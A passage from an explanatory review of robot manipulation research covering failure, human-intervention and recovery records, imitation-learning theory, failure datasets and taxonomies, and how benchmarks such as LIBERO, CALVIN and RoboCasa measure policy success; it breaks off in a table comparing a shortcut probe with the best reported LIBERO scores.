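# Failure, intervention and recovery data for robots: evaluation, runtime monitoring and uncertainty

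## What are failure, intervention and recovery records?

Failure, intervention and recovery records are data that robots produce when something goes wrong. A failure record covers an attempt in which the robot did not finish its task. An intervention record shows when a person took control of the robot and what the person did, and a recovery record contains the movements that brought the robot from an error back to a workable situation. Researchers use these data to measure what a robot can do, to raise an alarm while it works, and to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Most recent work concerns robot arms, some on mobile bases, that handle objects such as cups, boxes and laundry.

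### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A policy is the learned program that controls a robot. It turns camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and an instruction into movements. Engineers train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a script performing a task. A person usually demonstrates by teleoperation, steering the arm with a joystick or similar device while a computer logs the images and commands.

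The standard training method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. Engineers split the demonstrations into pairs of an observation o and an action a, then look for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all pairs. This makes the demonstrator's action as probable as possible given the sensor readings at that moment, but the formula doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task.

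A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a current example, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The parts are easier to see in π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It takes in recent images from several cameras, the robot's joint positions and a prompt such as "clean up the kitchen". A backbone of about 4 billion parameters processes these inputs, and a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, generates the movements.

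The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. In SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, a chunk has 50 steps of seven numbers each: three shift the gripper, three rotate it and one opens or closes it, according to *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026). The robot can execute just the first part of a chunk before the policy predicts again from new images, as *FoveaVLA* (2026) explains. Until then, the arm follows the old prediction, even if the cup has moved.

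Some recent policies are world action models rather than VLAs. These models also learn how a scene changes in response to an action. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA was promoting them in November 2026. The same kinds of record apply to them.

A rollout, or episode, is one attempt at a task by a policy. It runs from a starting state until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A person often judges the outcome on a real robot, while simulated benchmarks use code called a success checker.

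### What the records contain

All three kinds of record draw on the same step-by-step log. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm with occasional help. For every control step, they store the observation, the action, a reward and the next observation, along with a tag for what produced the action: the policy, one of two automatic helpers, or a person. Their software later uses this tag to copy the steps of helpers and people into the pool of demonstrations and leave out the policy's own steps.

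A failure case is a rollout that did not complete its task. It includes at least the observations, actions and outcome, and more useful cases also include the time and cause of the error. Each entry in *FailSafe* (2025), a dataset made in simulation, contains ten consecutive observations of the robot, the current sub-task and a label for whether there was a failure. If there was, the entry also gives the type of failure and an action that would correct it. Ai and colleagues use human annotators, who score each episode from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. These segments are coarse, so they give only an approximate time for the error.

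An error during a rollout is different from a failed rollout, since a robot can miss a cup, try again and finish the task. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the moment of error a failure state. A state qualifies if the robot's own action caused it, the goal is still unmet, continuing the current plan would not reach the goal, and some other sequence of actions still could. A cup that has slid a little but remains within the policy's plan counts as normal variation. A shattered cup is not a failure state either, because the task can no longer be completed.

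An intervention log records when a person took control from the policy, what the person did, and when control returned to the policy. Its distinctive field records who is in control at each step. The log should also give the reason for each takeover, because people step in for different reasons, sometimes before anything has gone wrong. Software can also trigger a takeover request. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for inserting plugs into sockets that pauses the robot and calls a person when the measured contact force differs too much from the force the policy predicted.

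A recovery trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that leads from an error back to a state from which the task can be finished. Its endpoint depends partly on convention. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a human takeover into a recovery segment, which returns the robot to a state like those found earlier in demonstrations of the task, and a correction segment, which then completes the current sub-task. Liu and colleagues count everything from the failure state to the end of the task as recovery.

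### One missed cup, three records

In an invented episode, a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. The policy moves the arm to the cup, but at 4 seconds the gripper closes on air beside it. The policy still lifts the empty gripper towards the shelf. At 6 seconds a person takes over, moves the gripper back and opens it above the cup, finishing at 8.5 seconds. The person then uses the gripper to grasp the cup and returns control to the policy at 11 seconds. The policy places the cup on the shelf at 16 seconds.

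| Field | Failure case | Intervention log | Recovery trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0 to 6 s | 0 to 16 s | 6 to 8.5 s |
| Observations | Images and joint angles up to the takeover | Images and joint angles for the whole run | Images and joint angles during the return to the cup |
| Actions | The policy's commands | Commands from the policy and the person | The person's commands |
| In control | Policy | Policy to 6 s, person to 11 s, policy to 16 s | Person |
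| Outcome | No cup on the shelf | Cup on the shelf, with help | Open gripper above the cup |
| Time of error | 4 s | 4 s if an annotator adds it; takeover at 6 s | 4 s, before the record starts |
| Cause | Gripper closed beside the cup | Person saw an empty gripper | Missed grasp |

The regrasp between 8.5 and 11 seconds is what Hu and colleagues call a correction segment. Their protocol would end the episode at 11 seconds, because everything after that starts from a state that the policy and the person produced together.

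Two of the entries depend on how the run is recorded. The takeover came two seconds after the error, so using the takeover time as the error time would place the error two seconds late. The failure case exists only because the record-keeper cut the run at 6 seconds, and a count of final outcomes would include the run as a success. Cutting the run is the better way to judge what the policy did without help, though nobody can know whether it would have gone back for the cup by itself.

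### Why demonstrations alone leave a gap

Demonstrations contain few episodes of this kind. Hu and colleagues found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. A policy that has just missed the cup has therefore had little training on what to do next. Its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and can take the robot even further from anything a demonstrator did, a problem researchers call compounding error.

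Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic analysis. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. With J(π) for the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) for the expert's,

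J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. The other arises because the policy may not recover for the rest of the run, which adds up to T steps of extra cost. The extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so a tighter proof could not remove the quadratic growth in general.

The picture changes when the expert also labels the states that the learner itself reaches. If ε is now the error rate on those states, then

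J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, provided the expert acts from then on. The proof swaps the expert for the policy one step at a time. Each swap adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree, and there are T swaps.

For a 30-second task with 20 control steps per second, T is 600. With ε at one in ten thousand, the first bound allows an extra cost of 36, and the second, with u = 5, allows 0.3. This comparison somewhat favors the second bound, because a low error rate is harder to reach on the messy states that a learner's own actions lead to. u stays small when the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, as with a missed grasp, but it can grow in proportion to T when one error ruins everything that follows, and the second bound then loses its advantage.

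Ross and colleagues built on this result with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a policy on demonstrations and runs it, the expert labels each state the policy visited with the right action, and the policy is retrained with those labels added to the dataset. They tried it on a kart-racing video game. A policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations fell off the track just as often when given more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get free.

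Labelling every state is hard on real robots. The 30-second task above would need 600 labels per run, as *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) points out, and the labeller would have to guess the right motor command for each one. It is more natural for a person to watch the robot and take over when necessary. The resulting intervention logs are a practical substitute for DAgger's labels, and several later training methods use them that way.

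The quadratic bound assumes that the learner can often match the expert's action exactly. This is reasonable when choosing among buttons, but not for continuous motor commands. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system tends to damp disturbances. Their result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time with little or no randomness. Policies that choose actions in chunks can avoid this problem. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured 19.8% success for single-step policies and 88.7% for chunked ones.

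Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that plain behavioural cloning avoids the blow-up if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. This is probably the best theoretical argument for collecting recoveries, although the theorem does not cover takeovers. Chunking has not closed the gap in practice. Hu and colleagues report that the best task-specific policies hang a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time, even after more than 5,000 demonstrations.

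### Which record serves which purpose

Capability evaluation measures what a policy can do, normally as the share of rollouts that succeed. It needs complete rollouts with their outcomes, including the successes, because a success rate can't be calculated from failures alone. The cause field helps engineers decide what to fix. When a failure state has a known recovery, engineers can also start the policy from that state and test whether it finishes the task. Liu and colleagues ran this test on OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that succeeded in 94.5% to 98.4% of ordinary rollouts, depending on the group of tasks. From failure states, it succeeded in 15.6% to 32.6%. Part of that drop is due to selection, because every test began where some policy had already gone wrong, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to selection alone.

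Intervention logs also record how much human help a robot received, which success rates don't show. Lin and colleagues compared two earlier training methods that both averaged 83.67% success over five real tasks, but one had a human intervention rate of 54.03% and the other 18.84%.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a rollout and raises an alarm if the robot appears to be failing or about to fail. It can be built without error times. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a network to estimate how many steps remain until success, using demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own rollouts, each labelled with how the episode ended. The estimate rises visibly when the robot makes a mistake. Testing a monitor, however, requires failures with recorded error times, which show whether an alarm came in time. In the cup episode, an alarm at 5 seconds would have been useful,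 but one at 15 seconds would have been worthless. Testing also requires successful rollouts, to count false alarms.

Uncertainty estimation means attaching a probability of success to a run. Ideally, about 70% of the runs given a 70% probability succeed. This requires rollouts that include successes and failures in their real proportions, along with any confidence signal the policy gave at the time. Many failure datasets do not meet these requirements. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes 5,202 recorded attempts on a real two-armed robot, of which 4,545 failed, and people steered the robot in all but 207 of them. The dataset is useful for learning to recognise failures, but its 87% failure rate reflects what the collectors wanted, not how often any policy fails. Takeovers are also a problem, because once a person has stepped in, the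 final outcome no longer shows whether the policy would have succeeded. The first 6 seconds of the cup episode therefore have no certain label.

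## Where does failure data come from, and what does it contain?

Researchers often discard a robot's failed attempts or give them only a coarse label, as the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes. A team that wants failure data can keep the failures its policy produces, stage failures on a real robot, or use software to corrupt recordings of successes. How much the team knows about each failure, and how closely the failures match those of a robot in use, depends largely on which method it chooses.

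### Keeping a policy's own failures

Evaluating a policy produces failed rollouts as a by-product, and somebody has usually judged the outcomes already. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,118 rollouts from a test of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, using cheap, open-source SO-101 arms. The policies failed in 73.4% of the rollouts, including all 270 attempts to clip a cable.

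One operator labelled each rollout as a success, a success with a poor finish, or a failure, without giving a time or a cause. Successful recordings stop at the moment of completion, while failed ones continue until the operator ended them. A network could therefore learn to identify failures by the length of the video and the idle arm at the end, so Selvaraj and colleagues advise users to clip the recordings or match their lengths.

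Simulation yields far more failure data. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in two simulators and kept 124,354 rollouts, of which 85,969 were failures. They added detailed labels to 29,500 rollouts, which a vision-language model drafted and people partly checked. *LEAF* (2026) provides a smaller simulated set of 3,303 trajectories, of which 2,260 failed. The set also includes the robots' repairs and repeated attempts.

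Policy rollouts are useful mainly because they produce failures that nobody had to imagine. Their main drawbacks are that they take time, can be unsafe on real hardware, and need manual labels to record more than the outcome.

### Staging failures on a real robot

A person controlling a robot can also make it fail on purpose. In ViFailback, the dataset from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, at least 4,338 of the 4,545 failures happened while a person was controlling the robot, so people must have caused most of them deliberately.

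Annotators then label each recording in three stages. First, they use sliders and buttons to mark the outcome, the key moment, the type of failure and the subtask in which it began. Next, they choose a correction from a menu and draw it on the image, for example as a blue arrow for "move up or down". Finally, a large vision-language model writes an explanation, and a person checks it. The team turned these labels into 58,128 question-answer pairs about the recordings to train and test other models.

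Staged failures provide real images and real physics, and the operator can choose which mistakes to include, but they are somewhat less realistic than a policy's own failures. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) introduces a set of teleoperated recordings across ten tasks and compares it with a policy's own runs on a soldering task. The policy's runs contained fewer kinds of failure but better reflected real execution. The difference in realism is plausible, since a person who pretends to miss a cup probably moves differently from a policy that misses it.

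### Corrupting successful demonstrations

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, built the dataset GuardianFail-36k without collecting any new failures for it. Their pipeline has five steps.

1. They gather successes. Scripts perform 52 tasks in RLBench, a simulator, and the real recordings come from BridgeDataV2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. They also reverse some real recordings by swapping the first and last images, so that "open drawer" becomes "close drawer". This adds about 20% more successes.
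2. They split each task into subtasks, such as grasping a cup and then placing it.
3. They corrupt the written plan. A language model replaces an object, or changes the place or state it should end up in. Simple rules reorder subtasks, delete one, or insert one that contradicts another.
4. They corrupt the execution. In simulation, software picks a subtask at random and changes the movement: the gripper stays open, misses the object, handles the wrong object, or leaves the right one in the wrong place or state. In a real recording the movement is fixed, so they change what surrounds it. They either rewrite the instruction so that it no longer matches the images, or replace the last image with the first, as if the robot had achieved nothing.
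5. They give a larger vision-language model the known reason for the failure, and it writes out the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

The resulting dataset has 36,876 examples, split about evenly between successes and failures. The execution examples contain images from before and after a subtask rather than video, so they can't show the moment something went wrong. A bigger limitation is that no robot fails in the real-robot half. For example, a recording of a cup being placed on a shelf is labeled a failure when the instruction is changed to mention the sink. These examples teach a model to compare images with instructions, but not what a slipping cup looks like.

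For *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) created 8,960 simulated failures by replacing part of a working script with code that makes an error, then discarding runs with unexpected collisions or jerky motion. They staged another 480 failures by teleoperating a real SO-100 arm. FailSafe's simulated failures also come from corrupted runs.

| | ViFailback | RoboFAC | GuardianFail-36k |
|---|---|---|---|
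| Size | 4,545 failures, 657 successes; 58,128 question-answer pairs | 9,440 failures, 1,282 successes; 78,623 question-answer pairs | 36,876 examples, about half of them failures |
| Robot | Real two-armed ALOHA | Simulated arms; real SO-100 | Simulated arm; real arms in BridgeDataV2 |
| Collection | 4,995 attempts by teleoperation, 207 by π0.5 | Corrupted scripts; teleoperation for the real part | Corrupted plans, movements, instructions and images |
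| Labels | Outcome, key moment, subtask, type, reason, correction | Outcome, subtask, type, explanation, correction | Outcome, type, written reasoning |

Corrupting data with software takes little effort, and the cause of each failure is known because the software introduced it. *FailureGen* (2026), a newer variant, generates video by transferring the motion from a recorded failure into a successful scene, using a network that predicts how the images would change. In a preliminary test, a detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failure intervals, compared with 28 when trained on real videos alone.

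### How well the trained models diagnose failures

Each team fine-tuned an open vision-language model on its own data. ViFailback's model answered 93.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 38.3% before fine-tuning. Its score on open-ended questions, graded by another AI model, rose from 33.0% to 72.6%. These scores mainly reflect new attempts at familiar tasks. The 500 test recordings were new, but the team trained on 95 of its 100 tasks and tested on 22, so at least 17 of the test tasks were also in the training data.

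RoboFAC's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.1 out of 100, compared with 57.4 for GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. The team had fine-tuned the RoboFAC model only on simulated recordings, and its lead was smaller on real ones, where it scored 68.9 and GPT-4o scored 65.9.

Pacaud and colleagues tested their model, Guardian, on three real-world benchmarks that it had not trained on. Its judgments of whether a subtask had succeeded were 86%, 77% and 85% accurate, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. They also ran RoboFAC's model, which scored 25%, 54% and 52%. Some of that shortfall may come from the format, because RoboFAC's model learned from videos and these tests use separate images. On one set of questions about plans, it was right only 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so it is hard to explain by poor diagnosis alone.

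On UR5-Fail, one of the three benchmarks, fine-tuning raised the model's score only when the training data included both simulated data and altered real recordings. Averaged over plans and executions, the model scored 73% before fine-tuning, 72% after fine-tuning on simulated data alone, 68% on altered real recordings alone, and 83% on both. Across four test sets with detailed labels, Guardian caught 96% of the cases in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state.

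### How researchers sort failures

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran four policies on four tasks with a real SO-101 arm, 20 times per combination. Of the 320 attempts, 181 failed. They used four categories:

- Grasp instability means that the gripper never gets a firm hold or loses the object.
- A repetition loop is a series of repeated movements without progress.
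- State mismatch means that the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, for example by carrying an object it never picked up.
- Precision misalignment means that the robot does the right thing but not accurately enough, as when a pen misses its holder.

Adding up their counts for the four tasks gives these totals:

| Category | ACT (53 failures) | SmolVLA (54) | Wall-X (39) | π0.5 (35) | All (181) |
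|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp instability | 50 | 50 | 39 | 32 | 171 |
| Repetition loop | 49 | 51 | 39 | 32 | 171 |
| State mismatch | 52 | 38 | 24 | 16 | 130 |
| Precision misalignment | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |

Yu and Qiu write that each failed attempt received one main category, but their table counts 489 labels for 181 failures, or about 2.7 each. The table therefore shows how often each problem appeared, not how often it caused the failure. These numbers are not enough to support their conclusion that unstable execution is the dominant source of failure, because a missed grasp, the repeated attempts after it and carrying nothing can all be part of one event. The difference in state mismatch between policies is more informative. State mismatch appeared in 98% of the failures of ACT, a small policy without vision-language pretraining, and in 46% of those of π0.5.

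Other teams classify failures differently. If the gripper misses the cup as it closes and the policy lifts the gripper anyway, the failure would get a different label in each scheme.

| Scheme | Categories | Likely label for the missed cup |
|---|---|---|
| ViFailback | 4: task planning, gripper pose, gripper state, human intervention | Gripper pose |
| RoboFAC | 6: skipped step, wrong object, position, orientation, grasping, timing | Position |
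| GuardianFail-36k | 5 for plans, 4 for simulated movements, 2 for real recordings | Imprecise grasp |
| Yu and Qiu | 4, as above | Grasp instability and state mismatch |
| RoboFailAtlas | 36 failure types, 15 unmet conditions, 3 recovery states | No contact with the target; grasp not achieved; not recovered |

The schemes define failure in different ways. Ye and colleagues define it as a departure from the correct command. A position error, for example, is p̃ = p + δp, where p is the right gripper position, p̃ the actual one and δp the error. This works well when software has added δp. With a real policy, nobody knows p exactly, since many positions would have allowed a good grasp. Yu and Qiu's categories describe behaviour that an observer can see, and they include repetition loops, which RoboFAC and GuardianFail-36k leave out. The omission probably results from the collection method, because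 altering one step of a script would not normally produce a loop.

Zhao and colleagues separately label what went wrong, which condition remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. A slipped object and a misplaced one can leave the same condition unmet, but an engineer would fix the two errors differently. Separate labels also capture errors that labels based only on the final outcome would miss. In their labelled set, 379 successful rollouts contain a local failure.

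### Why onset and cause are hard to label

An annotator needs only the last image and the instruction to label the outcome of the cup episode, but the onset of the failure is harder to label. The gripper closes on air at 4 seconds, but suppose the arm had been heading for the wrong spot since 3 seconds. If the policy predicted that movement as part of an action chunk, the mistake existed before the arm turned. An annotator could defend any of these times, and an alarm at 3.5 seconds would count as early if the onset were labeled at 4 seconds but late if it were labeled at 3.

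The cause of a failure is even harder to determine. The same video could result from a policy that misjudged the distance, a camera that shifted, or a worn joint that moved the arm less than commanded. Telling these apart would take another experiment, such as running the policy again after recalibrating the camera. Zhao and colleagues therefore record a cause only as a hypothesis or as unknown, and they instruct the annotating model not to infer a cause just because one event followed another. Human annotators agreed 92.5% of the time on failure types and unmet conditions, which are visible. The model's labels agreed with the human ones 82.2% of the time.

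Tests of general models show the same gap. On ViFailback's questions, GPT-4o was right about the outcome in 93.4% of cases, but it identified the key moment in 47.0%, the failure type in 40.9% and the subtask in 13.9%. About 87% of the attempts in the dataset failed, so a model that always answered "failed" would do nearly as well on the outcome question.

Video may also lack evidence of the failure. *Forge failure v1*, a set of 51 failed assembly attempts, includes the forces and torques at the robot's hand. One task is to insert a peg with a clearance of 0.114 mm. At that scale, a small camera image can't show whether the peg is touching the hole or stuck in it, but the force readings show this clearly.

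### What 100 natural failures cost

The Forge set also shows why natural failures are scarce. The policies that produced it failed in roughly 4% of attempts to insert a peg, and in about 1% of attempts to mesh gears or thread a nut. If a policy fails with probability p, collecting 100 failures takes 100/p rollouts on average, which is 2,500 rollouts at 4% and 10,000 at 1%. The standard deviation in the second case is about 1,000 rollouts. The failed attempts in the set last 18 seconds on average. At that length, 10,000 rollouts would take about 50 hours of motion, plus the time to reset the parts. If one failure in ten were a jam, collecting 100 jams at the 1% failure rate would take about 100,000 rollouts.

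The Forge documentation describes the few failures that do occur as "tail events, not a representative failure distribution", meaning the unusual cases that a nearly perfect policy still gets wrong. An engineer who wants data on jams caused by a tilted peg would have to make the task harder on purpose.

Weaker policies produce failures in fewer rollouts. At the 73.4% failure rate that Selvaraj and colleagues recorded, collecting 100 failures takes about 136 rollouts. But a weak policy's failures may not resemble a strong one's, as the difference in state mismatch between ACT and π0.5 suggests. Natural failures are representative only of the policy and conditions that produced them, so a collection becomes less relevant as the policy improves.

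### Do manufactured failures resemble natural ones?

Pacaud and colleagues compared their generated failures with natural ones by running a policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures per task by hand. The mix of failure types was similar. This supports their choice of categories, but the check covers only one policy in the same simulator, and it doesn't show that a generated missed grasp looks like a natural one.

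Altering a successful demonstration does not always make it fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object early, and then ran every altered version. In one test collection, the robot still completed the task in 1,196 of 1,680 runs (71%). Labeling altered demonstrations as failures without running them therefore risks teaching a model that harmless variation is failure.

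The same team trained a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, on either 140 fresh policy failures or 140 manufactured ones, with everything else matched as far as possible. They then measured how much higher the model's values were for successful actions than for failing ones. The gap was 0.014 after training on policy failures and 0.124 after training on manufactured ones. This is probably because a manufactured failure follows a successful run exactly until the alteration, so the data isolates the effect of the changed action. But the test cases were also manufactured, with the same kinds of alteration, which favours the manufactured training data. Xu and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show policy failures to be ineffective in general.

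UR5-Fail is a more direct test of transfer. Its 140 execution questions come from a policy's own rollouts on a real arm, while the incorrect plans in its 140 planning questions come from the same generator as Guardian's training data. Guardian scored 89% on the planning questions, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and both scored 77% on the execution questions. The samples are small, but the results give little reason to assume that skill at detecting manufactured failures transfers fully to natural ones.

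## What do LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboCasa measure?

LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboCasa are simulated benchmarks for robot arms that do tabletop and kitchen tasks. Each supplies demonstrations, a fixed set of test tasks and a success checker. Researchers train a policy on the demonstrations, run it hundreds or thousands of times, and report how often it succeeds. Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from these scores. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

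### LIBERO

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks for a single arm, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded using a SpaceMouse, a kind of 3D joystick. The goal of a task is a list of conditions, such as "the drawer is open" or "the bowl is on the plate", and the simulation stops as soon as all of them hold. Only these conditions count towards success, even if the robot knocked something over on the way.

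Most papers now use four suites of ten tasks:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot puts a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and only their positions show which one the instruction means.
- In LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same and the goal changes.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has ten longer tasks.

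Most of these papers don't study lifelong learning. They usually train a policy on all the tasks in a suite at once, then run 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite and 2,000 in total. The rollouts begin from fixed starting states that closely resemble those in the demonstrations. The score therefore measures how reliably a policy repeats familiar tasks in familiar scenes, which is much narrower than the lifelong learning that Liu, Zhu and colleagues set out to test.

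Recent policies score close to the maximum on LIBERO. By June 2026, the best reported scores for policies that learned only by imitation ranged from 98.8% on LIBERO-Long to 100% on LIBERO-Object. *OASIS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a more typical recent result, a 97.6% average, for a policy that first predicts the gripper's path. OpenVLA, a well-known VLA from 2024, scored 53.7% on LIBERO-Long.

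### CALVIN

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a robot can follow several instructions in a row. A Franka Panda arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured blocks. The desk comes in four versions, A to D, which differ in their textures and in the positions of the fixed parts. There are 34 tasks, and a checker judges success on each by comparing the state of the desk before and after. To open the drawer, for example, the robot must pull it out by at least 10 cm.

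To collect CALVIN's training data, three untrained people steered the robot arm for 24 hours with a virtual-reality headset. Their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects off the table. Only 1% of the recordings have instructions attached. Mees and colleagues chose this "play" data partly because it includes clumsy and exploratory movements, which they expected to help a policy learn to retry.

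CALVIN's main test has 1,000 chains of five instructions, such as "open drawer", "push block in drawer", "pick object from drawer", "stack blocks" and "close drawer". The arm starts each chain in a neutral position. The policy receives the next instruction only after completing the current one, so a chain ends at the first failure. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain, from 0 to 5. In the most common version, written ABC→D, engineers train the policy on desks A, B and C and test it on desk D.

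The first baseline completed 48.9% of first instructions and 0.08% of full chains, even when it was trained and tested on the same desk. By June 2026, the best reported score on ABC→D was 4.78. Chen and colleagues reached 4.57.

To see what such a score means, let N be the number of instructions completed in a chain. The average of N is the chance of completing at least one instruction, plus the chance of completing at least two, and so on up to five. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ. The score is then

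E[N] = p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵.

With p = 0.95, this gives 0.950 + 0.903 + 0.857 + 0.815 + 0.774, or about 4.30. A policy that fails one step in 20 scores 4.30 out of 5 but finishes only 77% of its chains. A score of 4.78 corresponds to p of about 0.985, so a gain of 0.48 points means the failure rate per step is more than three times lower.

The five steps are probably not independent, because they all happen at the same desk. A block that the robot pushed into a corner in step 2 may be hard to grasp in step 3. The arm also starts each later step wherever the previous one left it. The effect shows in the results of the first baseline, which completed the first instruction in 48.9% of chains. If the steps were independent, it would have completed two instructions in about 24% of chains, but it did so in only 12.9%.

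Stronger policies show a milder decline. *Long-horizon Compositional Manipulation via Meta-Network Dynamic Adaptation* (Bianchi, Amlal and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed at least one, two, three, four and five instructions in 97%, 94%, 90%, 83% and 77% of chains. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the success rate of each step among the chains that reached it, which falls from 97% on the first two steps to about 92% or 93% on the last two. Selection can hide part of this decline, since the chains that reach step 5 are probably easier.

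Policies with nearly the same average can also perform differently. In the same list, UniVLA scores 4.41 and π0.5 scores 4.42, but UniVLA completes the first instruction more often (99%) and the whole chain less often (75%). The whole-chain rate is more relevant for someone who needs a robot to complete long jobs.

### RoboCasa and RoboCasa365

*RoboCasa* (2024) introduced a simulator with 120 kitchens and more than 2,500 objects to test whether large amounts of varied simulated data can train general-purpose robots. Its 100 tasks are either atomic, requiring one skill such as turning a knob, or composite, requiring several in sequence. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations of each atomic task, according to *ROVER* (2025), and software generated many more from such recordings. The usual test covers 24 tasks with 50 rollouts each, in five fixed kitchens. The best reported score in June 2026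 was 79.2%, by the world action model X-WAM.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expanded the simulator to 365 tasks, of which 300 are composite. Its 2,500 training kitchens combine 50 floor plans, modelled on homes listed on the property site Zillow, with 50 styles of furnishing. Ten other kitchens are reserved mainly for testing. The robot is a Panda arm on a wheeled base, and it must drive around in 220 of the tasks. The training data include 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks, plus 10,000 generated demonstrations for each of 60 atomic tasks.

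The test uses 50 tasks in three groups, and the score is the success rate. Nasiriany and colleagues first trained four policies on the human demonstrations and tested them in the training kitchens. The two best did as follows:

| Group | Tasks | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 18 | 43.0% | 39.6% |
| Composite-Seen | 16 | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Composite-Unseen | 16 | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| All | 50 | 20.0% | 16.9% |

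"Unseen" means the main training data do not include the task. The benchmark also supplies 500 extra demonstrations for each of the 50 test tasks, including the unseen ones, for studying fine-tuning. A score on the unseen group is evidence of generalisation only if the policy did not train on these extra demonstrations.

The highest published score appears to come from a system not trained on any of this data. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software that lets GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, control the robot. The software measures the scene in 3D, shows the model a preview of each movement, and stops the arm when the movement goes wrong. It succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes in unfamiliar kitchens, with success rates of 92.2% on atomic tasks, 67.5% on seen composite tasks and 57.5% on unseen composite tasks.

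Auriga had not practised either composite group, so practice can't explain the 10-point gap between them. The unseen tasks may be somewhat harder, or the gap could be chance, since each group had only 80 episodes. A policy's lack of training on the unseen tasks may therefore not explain the whole difference between its scores on the two groups.

### High scores without language

Jiang and colleagues audited five benchmarks to find out whether a high score is good evidence of general skill. The audit covered LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboCasa, along with SimplerEnv, which recreates real robot set-ups in simulation, and RoboTwin 2.0, which has tasks for two-armed robots. They looked for four problems: shortcuts, gains too small to prove, policies that fit the test too closely, and scores that depend on where the training data came from.

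The probe is a deliberately simple policy designed to look for shortcuts. It has about 90 million parameters, most of them in DINOv2, a network pretrained on images. It has no large-scale robot training and, on LIBERO and CALVIN, it does not read instructions. Instead, it uses each task's number to look up a list of learned values. This works because the instructions come from a small fixed set, so the policy only has to know which task it faces.

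| Test | Probe | Best reported by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
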